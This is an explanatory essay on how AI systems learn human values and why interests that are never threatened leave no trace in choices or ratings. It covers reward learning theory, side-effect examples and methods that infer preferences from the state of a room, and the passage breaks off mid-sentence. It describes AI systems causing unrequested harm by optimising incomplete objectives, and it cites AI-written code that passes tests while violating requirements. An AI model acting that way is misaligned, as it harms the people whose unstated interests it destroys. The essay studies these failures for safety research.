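# Learning values that people never express because nothing threatens them

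## What background interests are and how machines learn what people want

Value learning is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to get machines to work out what people want, instead of having programmers write it all down. The machine learns from what people do, what they say and how they rate its work. Much of what people care about, such as breathable air or a steady supply of electricity, appears in none of these because nothing has ever endangered it. These are background interests, and a machine with no evidence that people value them may destroy them once it has options that people never had.

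Someone might ask a household robot to tidy the living room before their parents arrive. Robots that attempt this already exist. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports results from the company Figure, whose humanoid robots tried to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes that were new to them. They finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour.

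The speaker asks for a tidy room but also wants things that nobody adds to such a request. The letters on the table should be kept, the vase should stay whole, and the cushions should be arranged so that the place looks like home and not like a showroom. Further in the background, the speaker wants the air in the room to stay breathable, the power to still be on at dinner, and the parents to arrive alive. The speaker also doesn't want to be followed from room to room for the next ten years by a robot that reports what it sees.

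An interest is *at risk* in a choice if the person would choose differently without that interest. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "at risk". A *background interest* is something a person cares about that has shaped none of their observed choices, because nothing has put it at risk. For example, someone choosing between two flats with reliable power would pick the same flat if they didn't care about power, so that interest is not at risk. If one flat has daily blackouts, the interest may be at risk, but only if they would otherwise have taken that flat. If that flat is also damp, expensive and far from work, they would turn it down anyway, and an observer would still learn nothing about what they think of blackouts.

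Whether something is a background interest depends on the person and on which choices are on record. Breathable air is a background interest for most office workers, but not for a diver or for someone with asthma who has bought an air filter. An interest can be in the background without being weak. *Value Faces* (2026) deals with the values people display in conversation with different people, and its participants could regard a value as important while seeing that it hardly showed in a particular conversation.

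### Four reasons why a value goes unsaid

Some values are too obvious to state. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) describes conversation as a cooperative activity in which people follow certain maxims. Two of these are to say as much as the purpose of the exchange requires and to say no more than that. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, not two or six. Grice had doubts about the second maxim, because saying too much may only waste time and the separate maxim to be relevant may already cover the case. But he also saw that surplus information can mislead, because the hearer looks for a point in it. In one of his examples, a man is asked how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and replies that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The listener wonders what the friend might have done. "Tidy the living room,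 and please don't gas my parents" would have much the same effect, so a cooperative speaker has good reason to leave the obvious part out.

Customers also leave some of what they want from a product unsaid. Kano, Seraku and colleagues (1984), in *Attractive Quality and Must-Be Quality*, surveyed consumers about television sets and table clocks, and sorted product features by how they affect satisfaction. Customers are angry when a "must-be" feature is missing, but having it doesn't make them more satisfied. *Kano's Methods for Understanding Customer-defined Quality* (Berger, Blauth and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of car brakes, which cause dissatisfaction when they are bad but are merely what the customer expected when they are good. *The Kano Model* (Sauerwein, Bailom and colleagues, 1996) explains that customers don't ask for such features because they take them for granted.

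Kano's remedy is to ask two questions about every feature, such as how you feel if your skis grip well on hard snow and how you feel if they do not. Sauerwein and colleagues describe a study of the ski industry, with more than 1,500 customers, in which about half the answers put edge grip in the must-be class. By their scoring, good grip would add to the satisfaction of 40% of customers, while poor grip would displease 83%. Free servicing of the skis would add to the satisfaction of 89%, while its absence would displease 25%. Chapman and Callegaro (2022) tested the questionnaire and found several reasons to doubt its validity. They also found that its categories may be unreliable with fewer than 200 respondents. These problems cast more doubt on the percentages than on the idea of a must-be feature. A more important limit for machines is that somebody has to think of a feature before asking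 about its absence.

Other values are hard to put into words. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can keep her balance but can't explain how, and people can recognise a familiar face but can't list what distinguishes it. The British police of the time kept 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but even that was only one clue among others. The speaker's feeling for how the cushions should lie is this kind of knowledge. Sometimes the obstacle is a single term. In pilot work for *LKValues* (2026), a survey of values in Sri Lanka, many respondents rated "political freedom" as not very important when asked about it by name, but endorsed it more strongly when the question described a situation, which the researchers attributed to the term being unfamiliar.

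A person may also lack the means or the freedom to assert a value. Suppose the speaker has a lodger who hates having a walking camera in the house but cannot afford to move, so she stays and appears to consent. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) separates *revealed* preferences, the choices people make among the options they notice, from *considered* ones, the choices they would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. It also notes that values people hold as a society rarely appear as a separate choice that a recommender system could observe. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly says that collective goals can become hard to discover or express.

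People don't express background interests because those interests have never been at risk. Of the reasons values go unexpressed, this is the hardest for a learner to deal with, and it defines the problem. Obvious values usually leave some evidence, since drivers pay to have their brakes repaired and complain when the repair fails. People also act on tacit knowledge, so a householder who can't describe the right arrangement of cushions will still move them back. A lodger who says nothing to the landlord may still grumble to a friend, or leave if they can afford to. An interest that was never at risk prompts no such actions or complaints, and the person may never have thought about it. If an interest makes no difference to a choice, a learner can't infer it from that choice.

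The reasons overlap. Breathable air is both obvious and safe, but the learner lacks evidence of its value because it is safe. If people had to pay for air by the hour, it would be just as obvious, but their spending would show how much they valued it.

### Reward functions and where machines get them

A *reward function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, which a machine tries to make as large as it can. For the tidying robot, it might be ten points for every object in its proper place, minus one point for every minute the job takes. Anything without a term in that sum counts for zero, so the machine will give up any amount of it to gain one more point.

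Programmers can write such a rule for a board game but not for "a pleasant living room", so researchers have machines learn that rule from people.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means working out a person's reward function from what they do. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) credits the method to Ng and Russell in 2000 and describes it as extracting a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. For example, a learner watches a householder tidy up and favours the candidate reward functions under which her actions would have scored well. If she carries a vase to a high shelf before the children come in, candidates that give the vase some weight fit her actions better than those that give it none.

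People do not always act optimally. They dither, forget and give in to temptation. A man who walks past the salad and takes the cake may prefer cake, or may prefer salad but have a weak will. The same paper cites a 2018 argument by Mindermann and Armstrong that behaviour alone cannot determine both what a person wants and how rationally they pursue it, so the learner needs a further assumption about how people decide. Given suitable assumptions, the method can do well. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of how people weigh one another's interests, concludes that a model can recover the values behind a choice from the choice itself, in fine detail and with a fair estimate of its own uncertainty. That is encouraging for values such as generosity, which the games used in this research deliberately put at risk, typically by making the player give something up to act on them.

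Every learner of this kind also starts with a *prior*, the probability it assigns to each candidate before it sees the evidence. When the evidence fits two candidates equally well, the learner favors the one with the higher prior.

*Feedback learning* means working out a reward function from people's ratings or comparisons of outputs, and chatbot developers rely on it heavily. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. After many picks, a program gives every answer a score and adjusts the scores until they predict the picks. In the usual version, a two-point lead means the rater is expected to choose the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

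A user's choice between two answers is an imprecise measure of their values, even when the conversation is about those values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) examined conversations on values and controversial subjects in which users had compared answers and explained their preferences. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the user's values. Users mostly chose based on general quality, even when the two answers expressed very different values.

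Much of the field treats preferences as a stand-in for values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most of them rely on preferences and never define values. According to IEAI (2026), an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, most widely used systems are built on the assumption that a system that matches people's preferences will also match their values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) divides this position into three claims and disputes all of them: that people roughly maximise expected utility (the average worth of the possible results, weighted by how likely each is), that a reward function can represent their preferences, and that preferences adequately represent values. Background interests are a problem mainly for the third claim, at least where "preferences" means the ones a learner has seen.

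A *side effect* is a change a machine causes that its task did not require. A *constraint* is a limit the machine must not cross, however much it would gain by doing so. A penalty in the reward function is weaker than a constraint because a large enough reward can outweigh it. If the penalty for breaking a vase is fifty points, a robot that can gain sixty by breaking it will do so.

### Two early statements of the worry

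Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, illustrated the difficulty with a story in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). A man in a wheelchair watches a building burn with his aged mother inside. He owns an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time repeatedly until a specified outcome occurs. It does not take instructions in English, so he identifies his mother with a photograph and has the device favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

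Yudkowsky argues that the wish sounds safe to the person making it because "you don't even consider the plans that you assign extreme negative values." A human rescuer would not consider them either. Each patch forbids one bad plan and leaves the rest, and nobody can foresee which values a given plan will affect, so he concludes that no safe wish is smaller than the whole of human morality. In a May 2024 note, he objected to a common reading of the story. He wrote that his point was how complex human values are, and therefore how much a machine would have to be made to *want*, and that he had never argued that a superintelligent machine would be unable to understand or predict those values.

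The second statement deals with ordinary engineering. Six researchers, then at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, set out a list of practical research problems about accidents with learning machines. One of the examples in Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, is a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water standing in its path. If the robot gets reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for that. But the room holds many other "vases", such as electrical sockets that the robot might short out and walls that it might damage, and listing them all may not be feasible. (Software testers have the same trouble: Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, found that 34.4% of AI-written solutions that had passed a fixed set of tests still violated the task's requirements.)

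Amodei and colleagues traced the damage to the form of the objective. A reward function that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to everything else, so the machine may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage in its task. They suggested that the designer should have written something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". Like the Outcome Pump's owner, they did not have a list of those constraints.

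The vase is an easy case in one respect, because a learner could watch people walk around it. One view builds on this, holding that people's surroundings and the shortcuts they avoid reveal what they value. Another is that a learner can infer unstated rules as people do when they join a new workplace or country. Some argue that language models have already learned what goes unsaid from the enormous amount of human writing they trained on. A more cautious view is that the machine should preserve whatever it cannot learn about. Others suggest simply asking people what they would refuse to lose. Another view is that a value becomes visible when something threatens it, so the learner should look to the threat for evidence. Some doubt that a definite value always exists before the threat arrives.

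## Why choices and ratings carry no trace of an interest that is never at risk

Most programs that learn a reward function from behaviour assume that people usually pick the better option but sometimes slip. The standard model gives each option a score and makes the chance of picking it proportional to the exponential of that score. Suppose that two features of an option matter: f1, the hours it saves, and f2, which is 1 if the air stays breathable and 0 if it doesn't. The person gives these features the weights θ1 and θ2, and the learner has to work out both. The chance that the person picks option A is then

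P(A) = exp(θ1·f1(A) + θ2·f2(A)) / Σ exp(θ1·f1(X) + θ2·f2(X)),

where the sum runs over every option X on offer, including A.

If the air stays breathable whatever the person does, f2 has the same value c in every option. Each exponential then contains the same factor, exp(θ2·c), both above and below the line. The factor cancels and leaves

P(A) = exp(θ1·f1(A)) / Σ exp(θ1·f1(X)).

The probability of each choice does not depend on θ2, the weight on air. A learner that follows Bayes' rule multiplies its prior for each candidate reward function by the probability of the observed choice under that candidate. This probability is the same for candidates that differ only in θ2, so no number of observed choices changes their relative odds.

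The learner's estimate of θ2 can still change if its prior correlates the two weights. For example, if the prior has a positive correlation between valuing time and valuing clean air, the learner will raise its estimate of θ2 when it observes people hurrying. But that correlation comes from the prior, and no choice can confirm it.

More data doesn't help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions a learner cannot distinguish using demonstrations or comparisons, and often several fit equally well even with infinite data. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of the cancellation, showing that adding a constant to a feature throughout the training environment leaves the learner's belief about the weights unchanged.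 The learner would therefore draw the same conclusion about the value of clean air whether the air in training was always good or always foul.

### Comparisons and ratings

Feedback learning has the same gap. When a rater compares two answers, the usual model depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[θ1·(f1(A) − f1(B)) + θ2·(f2(A) − f2(B))])).

If neither answer affects the air, the second difference is zero, and θ2 drops out again. This also affects robots that choose their own questions. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a simulated robot arm show people pairs of movements and tell them which features to attend to. They point out that a pair of movements that doesn't differ in those features produces no information.

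*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) offers a way to look for values that leave no trace in chatbot data. A language model read pairs of answers from existing datasets and estimated, for each of 66 values, how likely a judge who held that value would be to prefer the first answer, the second, or neither. If the estimate for some value was "neither" on nearly every pair, a reward model could learn almost nothing about that value from those comparisons.

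Asking for absolute ratings doesn't solve this problem. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) notes that adding a constant to every reward leaves all the comparisons unchanged, and proposes adding judgements of whether a single answer clears each of two fixed thresholds. These judgements can show how good an answer is overall, but not how much of that goodness comes from the air, because a rater who has only seen answers that leave the air intact gives the same rating whether air accounts for most of it or none.

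The cancellation is exact only when the feature is the same in every option. The two flats in the earlier example differed in their power supply, but one was also much better in other ways. Suppose the better flat leads by six points before anyone counts the power supply. Under the model, a person who doesn't care about power has a 99.75% chance of choosing it, and a person who cares a lot has a chance of very nearly 100%. After a hundred such choices, all for the better flat, the odds that the person cares a lot have risen by a factor of only 1.28. Even this small shift depends on the model being right about how often people choose the worse option by mistake.

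### An option that only the machine has

In the first example, suppose option A saves an hour, option B saves none, and both leave the air intact. With θ1 = 1, the chance of picking A is e/(e + 1), or 0.73, whether the person doesn't care about air at all or θ2 is 100. If a machine then finds option C, which saves five hours but ruins the air, the person's choices between A and B can't show whether they would want it.

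| Option | Hours saved | Air | Score if θ2 = 0 | Score if θ2 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | intact | 1 | 101 |
| B | 0 | intact | 0 | 100 |
| C | 5 | lost | 5 | 5 |

The two candidates fit everything the learner had observed equally well, but the machine should now take C if θ2 is 0 and A if θ2 is 100, because C would then be a catastrophe. The best action changes at a weight of 4, and the learner's record gives no evidence about whether the person's weight is above or below that.

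The learner's choice therefore depends on its prior. Suppose the prior gives a 3% chance that θ2 is 100 and a 97% chance that it is 0. The average weight is then 3, so A scores 4 on average and C scores 5, and the learner picks C and ruins the air. If the 3% were 5%, A would score 6 and the air would be safe. A learner that maximises this average gains nothing from representing its uncertainty because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted, planning with an average over reward functions is the same as planning with the average reward function.

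Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a small test of this kind. A designer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target, preferring dirt paths to grass. Her training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the robot has to work on a map that is 5% lava, which she never thought about. A robot that takes her reward function literally may drive into the lava. Their robot takes into account that she wrote the function for a map without lava, where any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour, so the weight she happened to give it can't be trusted. They had the robot plan for the worst of the plausible weights, and it mostly avoided the lava. The drawback is that such a robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

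For many purposes, the missing weight doesn't matter. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a learner often doesn't need to find the one true reward function, because all the plausible ones lead to the same outcome in a given application. A robot that only ever chooses between A and B can be completely wrong about the value of air without harming anyone. The error starts to matter when the options change. According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), much early work could ignore the problem, until researchers used learned reward functions in new environments and found that it mattered.

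A constant reward for some good can matter even when the machine has no new way to destroy that good. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) considers tasks that end when the machine succeeds or fails. If the machine loses a point for every minute of work, it hurries to finish. If it also gains two points a minute for some background good, it does better by never finishing. Under the standard model, comparisons between equally long stretches of behaviour are the same with or without the added points.

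### When leaving something out is bound to do harm

Option C was invented to show the danger, but it is just as easy to invent a machine that ignores the air and leaves it alone. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when leaving something out of a machine's objective is sure to do harm. In their model, the world has several attributes, and the person is better off with more of any of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all rise together, and each has a minimum value. The machine's objective rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one, and the machine pushes that objective as high as the resources allow.

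Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every ignored attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its objective includes. This would increase the objective, so the process would not have settled. The argument holds however much the person values the ignored attribute.

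Ending at the floor might be tolerable if the floor is comfortable. The paper's second theorem gives two conditions that together make the outcome disastrous. First, for any level of well-being one names, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or worse than that level. (Mathematically, the set of feasible states with at least a given utility must be compact, for every level of utility.) Diminishing returns can produce this, when each further unit of resources spent on an attribute does less good than the last, until the benefit shrinks to nothing. Second, the floor of an ignored attribute must be low enough. When both conditions hold, full optimisation leaves the person below the named level, whichever attributes the objective includes and whatever method the machine uses.

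One example of the model is a recommender system that affects advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best mix is five of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14. In a simulation that starts with high diversity and well-being, overall utility rises for a while, levels off and then drops quickly. The same happens with any other pair of attributes in the objective.

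Breathable air meets the second condition better than most things, since running out of it is fatal. But the theorem describes where relentless optimisation ends up and doesn't give a time at which things go wrong, so a weak machine may stop long before then. The theorem also assumes that cutting back on any attribute frees resources for the others. A tidying robot gains nothing from worse air unless letting the air get worse makes tidying easier. Finally, the theorem assumes that the objective never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can end up better off if the machine holds the ignored attributes constant, or if someone keeps revising the objective and the machine wastes nothing and works slowly enough.

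The result about revision helps explain why people leave background interests out of an objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility from a little more of it, divided by the resources needed to provide it. An objective made of the most sensitive attributes guarantees improvement as long as the world stays close to where it started. When air is plentiful, a little more or less makes hardly any difference, so its sensitivity is low and a sensible designer would leave it off a short list of attributes. That decision is good for small changes but becomes a bad one as the machine moves the world further from its starting point, and someone has to notice this in time.

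The theorem applies to learned reward functions only when the learned weight is zero. A learner whose prior gives air some positive weight may still give it too little, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. So it matters a good deal where the learner's prior comes from.

### What fills the gap in practice

Nobody writes down a prior for a chatbot's values, but developers usually build the reward model, the program that scores answers in feedback learning, from a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama language models. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while a Llama-based model from the same developer,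 trained on the same comparisons, gave them to variants of "Freedom".

To test whether more comparisons would remove such differences, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed at first, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the two families close together, and models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. These were small models scoring single words rather than full conversations. But comparisons have at least some bearing on love and freedom. If the effect of the starting point persists despite so much partly relevant evidence, it should persist even more where comparisons have no bearing. Training on other subjects might still shift how the model values air, since a neural network uses the same parameters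 for everything, but no data would keep that shift in the right direction.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tests a way for robots to detect features that a person's teaching missed. In one example, a robot learns from demonstrations to carry a coffee cup. In the demonstrations, the cup always stays upright, but its distance from a laptop varies a lot. The robot treats consistency as a sign that the teacher was taking care and wide variation as a sign that the teacher may have neglected the feature, so it asks about the laptop. In a study with 12 people, naming the neglected feature led to demonstrations that improved the learned reward function, while just asking for more demonstrations made it slightly worse.

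This method can mistake a feature that never varies for the one the teacher took most care over, because that feature is the steadiest. As a safeguard, the robot compares the variation it sees with simulations in which the teacher either does or doesn't attend to the feature. If the feature can't vary in the simulations either, both predict the same thing and the comparison is useless. If it can vary in the simulations but couldn't in the teacher's kitchen, the robot will infer that the teacher took care to keep it steady, though no care was needed. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that features may stay constant or be rare in training, and that any weight on a feature without adequate supervision fits the data equally well.

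The method also relies on a list of candidate features, from which a language model removes those that seem irrelevant to the task. In the October 2026 version, Merker and colleagues start the weights of apparently irrelevant features close to zero. That makes sense for the apple and the fork on the table, but a language model asked what matters for carrying coffee might well leave out the air in the room. The robot would then start with exactly the prior that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell warn about with their theorem.

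A learner also has to guess when two features vary but always vary together. If f1 and f2 are equal in every option, the choice probabilities depend only on the sum θ1 + θ2, so the learner can't tell how much the person values each feature. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used this to test whether language models generalise by a value or by a surface feature that accompanied it. In one example, a patient always picks doctors who explain the treatment options thoroughly, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant could conclude that the patient likes explanations or that the patient likes family doctors.

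In one experiment, each model received 5, 20 or 40 choices by a user who consistently preferred, for example, a formal assistant that avoided harm to an informal one that was fair. The styles were then swapped, and the model had to predict whether the user would pick the informal assistant that avoided harm or the formal one that was fair. Across nine models, the prediction matched the user's value only 30% of the time, and every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing. More examples made no difference. Telling the models to go by the value raised the rate to 33%, while having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. The rate also varied by value, reaching 51% for tradition.

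The test is harsh, because in real life a value and a style rarely go together perfectly. Ashkinaze and colleagues concede that going by the value isn't always the reasonable prediction, since people sometimes do choose on style. The models saw only examples in a prompt, with no training on the task, and all nine date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better. Still, when the evidence couldn't separate a value from a surface feature, these models tended to favor the surface feature. A learner has even less evidence of a background interest, which, unlike the values in this test, has played no part in the user's choices.

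### Threats that are rare

Few interests are perfectly safe, as power cuts and gas leaks show. Suppose an interest is at risk in one choice in 10,000 and a learner has a record of 1,000 choices. The chance that the record contains no such choice is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. The learner would need nearly 7,000 choices for a 50% chance of seeing at least one, and about 30,000 for a 95% chance.

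Threats to an interest are not spread evenly. In practice they cluster, so a town in a storm has a week of blackouts while a city with a good grid has none for years. If threats were spread evenly, a company with a million choices on file would expect about a hundred that put the interest at risk. But a million choices from cities with good grids may include none made under a threat to the power supply. A danger that only a new machine could create does not appear in the human record at all, however long the record is.

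When the learner does see a choice that puts the interest at risk, it learns less than it needs. Suppose a person turns down option C for A, giving up four hours to keep the air. Under the model, someone with no interest in air would do this about 1.8% of the time, someone with a weight of 10 would do it 99.75% of the time, and someone with a weight of 100 would do it practically always. One refusal therefore favors a weight of 10 over a weight of zero by about 55 to 1, but hardly distinguishes 10 from 100. It sets a lower bound of around 4 on the weight and no upper bound.

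The lower bound set by the person's refusal is enough if the machine's possible gains are about the same size as the person's. But suppose the machine finds a way to save 50 hours that would make the air unbreathable. It should go ahead if the person gives breathable air a weight of 10, but not if the weight is 100, and the refusal is consistent with both. To set an upper limit on the weight, the learner would need to see someone accept the loss of breathable air for a large enough gain, and people rarely do that.

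### Limits that don't bind

Economists study a form of this problem in which someone maximises one thing subject to limits on others, as a shopper does with limited money and time. A limit *binds* if the best choice reaches it, and is *slack* if the best choice leaves room to spare. Each limit has a multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable result would improve if someone loosened the limit. *Duality in Optimization* (2026) explains why economists call it the shadow price. The multiplier of a slack limit is zero, because more room doesn't help someone who isn't using all the room they have.

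An exercise in Osborne's *Mathematical methods for economic theory* shows that this zero multiplier has little to do with importance. The aim is to get as close as possible to the point (4, 4) while keeping x1 + x2 at or below 4 and x1 + 3x2 at or below 9. The best allowed point is (2, 2), where the first limit binds with a multiplier of 4. The second sum is only 8 there, so the second limit is slack and its multiplier is zero. An observer who saw only the choice of (2, 2) would have no reason to think the second limit existed.

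If a new technology removes the first limit while the second stays in force, the best point becomes (3.3, 1.9), and the multiplier on the second limit rises from zero to 1.4. A machine that had never learned of the second limit would go to (4, 4), where the second sum is 16. The second limit was just as firm all along, but it had no effect because the first one stopped people before they got near it. In the same way, people's lack of power has protected many of the things they care about.

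Programs that learn limits from demonstrations also have this gap. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a program that samples many possible versions of the limits, all of which fit the demonstrations. The demonstrations don't determine the limits where these versions disagree, and the program uses the disagreement to decide which further demonstrations would be informative.

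An interest may have been at risk even when its limit is slack, because a slack limit can still determine the choice. Osborne says only that *small* changes in a slack limit have no effect. Suppose a town carts its rubbish to a landfill 30 kilometres away. Its air is far cleaner than the legal limit requires, so relaxing the limit by 1% would change nothing, and the multiplier is zero. But burning the rubbish in the town square would be much cheaper, and it would push the smoke far over the limit. Without the limit, the town would burn it.

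*Redundant and Non-Binding Constraints in Linear Programming Problems* (Telgen, 1978) defines a limit as non-binding if removing it entirely would leave the best solution unchanged. By that test the town's limit does bind, and the townspeople's interest in clean air was at risk after all. In the choice model, f2 was the same in everything the town did but not in everything it could have done. The landfill trips alone give a learner no evidence about air, but a learner that also knows what a bonfire would have saved can work out that the town gave up those savings to keep its air clean.

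## The view that surroundings and avoided shortcuts reveal what people value

The town that carts its rubbish 30 kilometres instead of burning it gives two signs that it values clean air: its air is still clean, and it has passed up an easier way to get rid of the rubbish. Two lines of research from around 2019 use these kinds of evidence. In one, the learner infers what people value from the present state of the world, because people have already arranged it to suit themselves. In the other, the learner looks for shortcuts that people could gain from but don't take, and infers a rule against taking them. Both methods give the learner evidence about choices it didn't observe, which may have been affected by interests that played no part in the choices it did observe.

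### Reading a room

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) describes a case in which Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in its path. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and many routes would have broken the vase. Because the vase is still intact, the robot can infer that she probably cares about vases, without having watched her walk.

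Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, is a form of inverse reinforcement learning that uses only the last state, s0, instead of a full sequence of states and actions. To make up for the missing data, it needs a list of features that might matter, a model of how actions change the room, and an assumption about how many steps Alice has taken.

It applies the choice model described earlier to Alice's steps, scoring each action by the total reward she can expect from it. For any candidate weights θ, the robot can then calculate the probability of any complete past. It adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end in the room as it now stands:

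p(s0 | θ) = Σ p(past ending in s0 | θ).

The robot then searches for the θ that makes this sum largest, after allowing for a prior. For each possible past, it calculates which small change in θ would make that past more probable. It averages these changes, giving more weight to pasts that are more probable given the room and the current θ. It moves θ a little in the averaged direction and repeats the process. Finally, it adds the weights it inferred for Alice to those in its instructions, with a multiplier λ that sets how much the instructions count.

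Suppose Alice can cross the room by two equally long routes, one of which goes through the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she is equally likely to take either route each time, so the chance that it is still whole after five crossings is 1 in 32, or about 3%. If she cares a lot, the chance is close to 100%. A whole vase therefore favours caring over not caring by about 32 to 1. If one route also crosses a carpet that shows no footprints, the room looks the same whether or not she walked on the carpet, so the robot learns much less about what she thinks of carpets.

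### Five test rooms

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small grid worlds where the instructions usually left out something Alice wanted. They compared it with a robot that followed the instructions literally and with two robots that were penalized for changing things. One was penalized for any difference from the room's starting features. The other used *relative reachability*, a penalty for making states of the world harder to reach.

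| Room | Instructions only | Penalty on any difference | Relative reachability | Simulating the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apple picking | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, full instructions | succeeds | only if the penalty is small | only if the penalty is small | succeeds |
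| Batteries, partial instructions | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Far-away vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the first room, a vase stood in the way, and only the robot that followed its instructions literally broke the vase. The second room adds a toy train that runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot penalized for any change in the room broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. The algorithm gave a negative weight to broken trains and no weight to the train's position, which changes constantly and doesn't help explain the state of the room.

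In the apple room, the robot had no instructions. There were three apple trees and a basket that had been empty when Alice began and now held two apples. The algorithm inferred that she wanted apples in the basket, so the robot picked more, whereas with either penalty it picked none.

The battery room shows most clearly why a penalty on change isn't enough. The train stops if it goes ten steps without a new battery. Alice began with two batteries, and one is now gone. When the instructions mention only the purple door, the robot has to work out that Alice wants the train to keep running. Both penalties count using the second battery as a side effect, so the robot doesn't use it and the train stops. The algorithm infers from the missing battery and the running train that Alice used the battery to power the train, so it does the same. It also infers that she dislikes batteries, since wanting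 fewer batteries and wanting a running train explain the room almost equally well. That error is harmless here, but it would matter if the robot could throw batteries away.

In the last room, the vase is on the robot's shortest path but nowhere near Alice's. Alice would have left the vase whole in any reasonable past, whatever she thinks of it, so its weight cancels much as the weight on air did in the choice model. The algorithm gives broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot breaks the vase. The simple penalties do better here because they protect the vase without evidence that Alice cares about it.

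### A vase saved by a past that never happened

That failure occurred when the robot knew where Alice had started. Shah and colleagues also tested a robot in the same rooms that considered every starting point equally likely, and it went around the far-away vase. If Alice had started at the purple door, her shortest path to her goal would have gone through the vase. The robot was therefore considering some pasts in which Alice could have broken the vase, and in those pasts the intact vase was evidence that she cared about it.

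Suppose a careless Alice would have broken the vase from one in ten of the possible starting points. She would then leave it intact 90% of the time, while a careful Alice always would, so an intact vase is evidence that Alice is careful, with a likelihood ratio of 1.11 to 1. This evidence is weak, but it may be enough to justify a detour around the vase if the detour takes little extra effort.

Alice actually started in the corner and had no reason to go near the vase, so the robot wrongly inferred that she had taken care to avoid it. It would have inferred the same about a cobweb in that spot, even if she would have been glad to see it go. The vase survived because the robot's ignorance of the past gave it a slight bias towards keeping things as they are. This bias protects only things that Alice could have destroyed from some starting point. If the robot is sure that she couldn't have removed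 the air from any starting point, it learns nothing about whether she values air.

The robot's inferences also depend on how long it assumes Alice has been acting. If it assumes she has taken only a step or two, almost any goal could explain them. If it assumes too many steps, it still tends to infer correctly what to avoid, since a vase that has survived longer is better evidence of care. But it gets worse at inferring what Alice wants done, because someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps can't have wanted them much.

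### From grids to simulated bodies

These experiments were small enough for the algorithm to work through every possible past. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) sampled plausible pasts instead. They trained one neural network to predict the action that led to a state and another to predict the state before that action. The program runs these networks backwards from the observed state to generate the pasts. It then starts from the beginning of each past and runs its current estimate of the person's behaviour forwards, which simulates what the person would have done if that estimate were right. It adjusts the reward function to make the forward and backward runs more alike. For example, if a vase is whole in the observed state, the backward runs can't include breaking it, so if the forward runs do, the program lowers the reward for breaking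 it.

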